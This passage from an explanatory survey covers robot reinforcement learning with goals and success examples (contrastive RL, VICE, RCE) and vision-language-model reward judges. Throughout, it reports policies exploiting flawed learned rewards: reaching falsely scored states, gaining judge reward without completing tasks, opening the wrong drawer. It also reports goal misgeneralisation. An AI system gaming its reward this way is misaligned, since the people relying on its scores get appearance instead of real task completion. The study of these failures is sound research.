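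Depth also changed what the score measured. In a U-shaped maze, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places near the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor. Contrastive RL is meant to measure how reachable a goal is, but if the network is too small, its scores can reflect straight-line distance instead, the same fault contrastive RL was supposed to correct in earlier methods.

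The humanoid's behaviour also shows how much a goal leaves unspecified. With a 4-layer network, it fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 layers it walked. With 256 layers, it learned to fold itself over a maze wall instead of going round it.

Adding layers greatly lengthens training, from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. Greater depth also helped little on fixed datasets, and it sharply reduced performance in two of three OGBench environments. During live practice, deeper networks did better partly because they explored more widely, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. Exploration wasn't the only reason, since deep networks also learned more than shallow ones from the same varied experience.

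Contrastive RL explored surprisingly well even without the varied practice goals of Skew-Fit. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated arm one difficult goal, such as a peg in a hole, and had it pursue that goal in every attempt. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of the arm tasks. Contrastive RL first succeeded after about 3,200 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,300 at moving a block between bins and 15,900 at inserting the peg. It learned to reach, then push, then grasp, and did better than when it practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people. It also beat a standard method that used a hand-written reward with partial credit.

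Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked, but they found that it stopped working when a single network replaced the inner product of two representations. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace the effect to those representations. In their account, the representations create an implicit reward that favours exploration until the robot reaches the goal and favours repeating the success afterwards. Nobody wrote this reward, and it changes as the robot learns. The researchers used this understanding to make exploration take safety into account.

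### Goals that are thousands of steps away

More data does not solve the longest tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline methods, including contrastive RL, on up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four test tasks, and all of them failed completely at rearranging eight cubes.

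Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, because bootstrapping errors build up from one prediction to the next. They showed this with a simulated combination lock, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. A network that bootstrapped one step at a time matched its training targets about as well as one that bootstrapped 64 steps at a time, but its values were much less accurate. Contrastive RL avoids this build-up and did much better than the other standard methods in a giant humanoid maze, but its policy still has to choose the right action for a very distant goal. SHARSA, their proposed method, reduces both problems by choosing nearby subgoals. It made real progress on all four tasks but did not master them all.

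Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, another paper from Levine's group, learn long journeys by joining shorter ones. If the value of a goal is γ to the power of the number of steps to it, then for any state w on the way

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

with equality when w lies on a shortest route. At best, each round of joining doubles the distance covered, so a goal 1,000 steps away takes about ten rounds instead of 1,000. A learned value function makes mistakes, and choosing the best w from all states would pick out the most overestimated one. The method therefore considers only states between s and g in the same recording. It outperformed earlier offline methods on long simulated tasks.

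Transitive RL assumes that the same action always has the same result. Under that assumption a robot can reach an exact state, but real robots' actions have varying results. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives the example of an action that is equally likely to leave the robot one step from the goal or ten. Transitive RL estimates the distance as if the robot could choose the closer place, so it puts the goal 2 steps away when the true value corresponds to 6.4. More data doesn't correct this error. GTRL adds an ordinary one-step bootstrapped target, which averages over both results, and it had the highest average success on 19 OGBench tasks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) still joins segments but trains the shortest ones first, so that each longer estimate builds on ones already trained.

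### When the task is not a state

These methods need no reward function or distance measure, but they do need a goal that captures the task. In OGBench, a goal is normally a complete state, including details the user may not care about. In the experiments with very deep networks, a goal can be just part of the state, such as a position, and in the billion-step experiments it includes only the information relevant to success. In both cases, a person does a small part of the task specification by deciding which details count.

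Some tasks, such as patrolling a building or carrying a full cup without spilling, have no final state that shows the robot did the job properly. A designer could add a record of visited rooms to the patrolling robot's state, but designing that record is much like designing a reward. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive RL covers only goal-reaching and leave open how to use it on other problems.

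Other tasks have many acceptable end states. C-learning could in principle add up the future probabilities of all of them, if someone could list them. RCE adapts the C-learning loss so that the user can supply examples of them instead.

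## Learning from examples of success: VICE, VICE-RAQ and RCE

Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm to put a book in any free slot on a shelf, giving it 80 images of the book in different slots. The arm started each attempt at a random position with the book in its gripper. After about three hours of practice, it usually chose the nearest slot, which a single goal image would not have allowed.

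The simplest way to learn from such examples is to also collect images of failure and train a success classifier on both. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability of success. This reward often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to success, so the robot gets partial credit without anyone designing it by hand.

### Why a fixed classifier fails

A classifier can do well on test images and still make a poor reward. Test accuracy is an average over images much like the training set, while the policy is trained to reach whatever states score highest. If a classifier wrongly accepts one failed state in a thousand, a robot that passes through 6,000 states in training will come across about six such states. If they are easier to reach than real success, the robot will learn to go back to them. This is classifier exploitation, a form of reward misspecification in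 which the faulty reward is learned.

More images of failure prevent this only if they cover everything the robot might do, which the user can't foresee. The policy also keeps changing, so it reaches states that nobody had seen when the user collected the images.

### VICE: success as an event

VICE treats success as an event that has some probability of happening at each step. The policy maximises the probability of the event, and the user chooses when it should happen. Under the ALL query it should happen at every step, and under the ANY query at least once. (There is also an AT query, for one particular step.)

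Suppose an attempt lasts two steps, with an independent 0.3 chance of the event at each. The probability that the event happens at both steps (the ALL query) is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that it happens at least once (the ANY query) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The choice of query can change which policy is better. A second policy with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same ALL probability, 0.09, but its ANY probability is 0.91.

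The logarithm of the ALL product is a sum of log probabilities, so the ALL query amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the log probability as the reward. It suits tasks like balancing, where a single lapse is a failure, while ANY suits tasks that the robot only has to finish once. When Fu and colleagues had a simulated arm throw a block at a target, the block's average distance from the target was about the same under both queries, but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. The theory predicts this difference, but the results varied a lot over the five runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence for it.

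VICE learns the probability of the event from success examples, in a repeating cycle:

1. The policy acts and records the states it visits.
2. The classifier trains to tell the user's examples from these states, which all count as negative examples.
3. The policy trains on the new scores.

If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state becomes a negative example in the next round and its score falls. Real successes become negative examples too, but they resemble the user's positive examples. The classifier is therefore trained on such states with both labels, and it scores them higher than false successes, which appear only as negatives. This works as long as the user's examples cover the kinds of success that the robot reaches.

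In one simulated task, a four-legged robot called Ant had to crawl to a point 3 m away, with 500 success examples to learn from. Under the ALL query, it ended up 0.64 m from the goal on average with VICE and 2.71 m away with a fixed classifier, hardly any closer than where it started. VICE also did better than the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, which left the robot 1.61 m away. The true signal gives no guidance until the robot first reaches the region, whereas the classifier's score can rise on the way there. In an easier maze task, where guidance matters less, the true signal did better than VICE (0.11 against 0.20). The choice of query made little difference to VICE in any of these tests.

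However, VICE was impractical for a physical robot. It needed 10,000 success examples for a pushing task with camera images, and each example had to include an action as well as a state. It also learned only from newly collected experience, which can require millions of steps.

### VICE-RAQ: asking a person

Singh and colleagues made VICE off-policy so that it could reuse stored experience. The success examples didn't include actions, so they used the current policy to choose one for each example. They also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure, for example, gets the label 0.7.

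VICE-RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries) manages with fewer examples by having the robot occasionally show a person an image and ask whether it counts as success. It asks about the state with the highest score since the last query, which is either a real success or an error that the policy is likely to exploit. Asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, a common approach in machine learning, worked poorly. The policy isn't drawn to those states, so errors there do little harm.

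If the person answers "yes", VICE-RAQ adds the state to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because VICE already counts the state as negative. The answers therefore mainly correct cases where VICE treats a real success as a failure because the original examples didn't include anything like it.

Singh and colleagues tested four methods on a physical arm, with 80 success examples per task and ten trials of each trained policy.

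| Task (success rate) | Queries | VICE-RAQ | VICE alone | Queries alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the states the robot visited. VICE alone failed completely on one task, and queries alone failed completely on another. These failures are weak evidence about which method suits which task, because in simulation both methods often succeeded in some training runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ was more consistent.

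VICE-RAQ's queries put a person's judgement back into the reward, but the person sees only the camera image and, like the classifier, misses damage outside the frame.

### RCE: predicting success without a reward

VICE learns a reward and then a Q-function for it. RCE (recursive classification of examples) has a single classifier that predicts directly whether the robot will succeed later. Training maximises the average of

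(1 − γ) log C(s*, a*) + γw log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a))

where s* is a success example, a* is an action that the current policy would take there, and s and a come from stored experience. This is the C-learning loss with success examples in place of the next state and without a goal as input. The weight w is again the classifier's odds at the next step, so high values spread backwards from the examples.

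Eysenbach and colleagues proved that RCE converges when states and actions are few enough to list in a table. They then tested it on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. RCE did better than every earlier method on all seven, and it learned to hammer in a nail and to move an object between bins, where the other methods made no progress. The strongest competitor, SQIL, gives a reward of 1 to success examples and 0 to everything else, and it made progress only on the two easiest tasks. RCE often needed far fewer than 200 examples. It did about as well with 20 for pushing and with one for opening a drawer.

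The examples gave the robot more guidance than the outcome alone. For opening a drawer, they showed the gripper touching the handle as well as the drawer open, and for the bin task, they showed the object inside the gripper. If a user photographed only the open drawer, the robot would have to discover the handle on its own. The bin task also required a change to how RCE combines its two copies of the classifier, because the predictions were too low.

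RCE's predictions are poorly calibrated, so an output of 20% doesn't mean that the robot succeeds one time in five. The policy uses only the ranking of actions, but a user couldn't rely on the number to decide whether to let the robot try. RCE and the other methods also failed on camera-image versions of the harder tasks, though RCE did learn from images to reach for objects and to clear an object off a table. For the clearing task, the researchers made success examples by deleting the object from the scene, and they counted the task as done when the object was out of sight, so hiding the object would also count as success.

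### What the examples cannot show

The ambiguity about how often the user tried for each outcome follows from Bayes' rule:

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

where all the probabilities refer to the user's own behaviour. The examples show only p(s | success), the share of successes that look like s. How likely s is to count as a success also depends on p(s), how often the user was in that state at all.

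Suppose someone tidying a room supplies 80 pictures of things on a high shelf and 20 of things on a low one. If they used the high shelf 80 times and the low one 20 times, both shelves always count as success. If they used the high shelf 160 times instead, the same pictures mean that the high shelf counts as success only half the time.

RCE normally assumes that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's stored experience. If 20% of the robot's shelf visits were to the high shelf and 80% to the low one, the ratios are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The high shelf then looks 16 times as good, only because the robot rarely goes there. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that VICE implicitly makes the same assumption.

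Their alternative is to plan for the worst case, by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable assumption about the user's visits. The least favourable assumption gives little credit for successes that the policy reaches often and more for those it neglects, so the best reply is to spread visits across the examples. If the robot uses the high shelf for a share x of its visits, its worst-case score is proportional to

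(√(0.8x) + √(0.2(1 − x)))²

This gives 0.8 for always using the high shelf, 0.2 for always using the low one, and the maximum of 1 for matching the user's 80/20 split. A policy that matches the split still works if some examples are mislabelled. But it also copies the user's habits, and the robot can no longer use whichever slot is nearest, which was the main attraction of the bookshelf task. Whether this protection against mislabelled examples is worth it depends on how much the user trusts them.

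In practice, RCE moves towards this behaviour when it keeps collecting experience. The more often the policy visits a success state, the more often that state appears among the stored states, which lowers its score. In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, RCE went straight to the nearer group when its data was fixed and visited both when it kept collecting data. The proof that the worst-case policy is stable under this process is weak because it assumes the robot can spend all its time in success states.

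Even with a correct reward, a policy may learn a different goal that coincides with the intended one throughout training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. If the free slot was always next to a red book during practice, the robot may have learned to put books next to red ones. If so, when someone moves the red book, the robot will skilfully put the next book in the wrong place. More varied practice makes this less likely. In one RCE test, the arm reached for objects of sizes absent from the success examples, although it had practised on many sizes.

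### Success classifiers in later robot systems

Levine's group later included success classifiers in *SERL*, software for training physical robots (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Users can choose a fixed classifier, VICE or a hand-written reward. In experiments, the group used a fixed classifier for routing a cable and moving an object between bins, and a hand-written reward for inserting a circuit-board component. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

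Its successor, HIL-SERL, also uses a fixed classifier. Luo, Xu and colleagues describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For each task, they collected about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes. The classifiers were generally over 95% accurate. The robot reached a 100% success rate on every task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training.

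Fixed classifiers had failed on all three of Singh and colleagues' tasks. They probably worked here because the robot had less opportunity to find their errors. Training started from 20 to 30 demonstrations for each task, and on most tasks a person took over when the robot went wrong. Both required the remote operation that success examples were supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers also collected extra images where the classifier made mistakes, and tasks with grasping had a small hand-written penalty for needless gripper movements.

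A fixed classifier can also stop working when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that such a classifier agreed poorly with human judgements of success after a change in lighting. Their system updates the classifier during training, using frames that a person confirms as successes as positive examples and all other frames as tentative negatives, much as VICE does. It never uses the classifier's own predictions as positive examples, so the classifier can't reinforce its mistakes. After each change, the updated classifier came to agree with the person again. But the person sometimes confirms a success late or not at all, so this agreement doesn't exactly measure accuracy.

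### One judge for every task

Training a classifier for each task takes work, so researchers have turned to vision-language models, which can judge a video against a written instruction. In *RoboReward* (2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, including Levine, tested 22 of these models on 2,831 robot recordings and found that none did well across all tasks. They then trained their own model. Since most recordings show successes, they created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not followed, the reverse of hindsight relabelling. On a physical robot, rewards from their model worked better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from a person.

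Robots can also exploit these models. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, most failures were of this kind. A stricter threshold can help. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) gave too many false positives when it answered yes or no, and accepting only answers with a "yes" probability above 0.8 greatly reduced them.

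Better training data also helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Robometer* (2026), the RoboReward model labeled many failures as successes while a robot was learning, whereas Robometer identified 18 real successes and no false ones. Yet in the *CriticHack* experiments, Robometer led robots to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues found that it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure hid this problem because such failures were a minority.

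Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. A person or a simulator labels a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, and the user compares the average score of the wrong-object attempts with the average score of the attempts that wrong-object attempts could replace. For the drawer, these averages were 0.61 and 0.32, so training should make wrong-drawer openings more common, and it did. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven of those studies Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training.

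They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. In a task where the arm had to stack a particular cube, training on the original reward had raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. Training on the fixed reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. But resetting the other objects also hides any damage to them, so the robot loses no reward for knocking something over on the way to the right cube.
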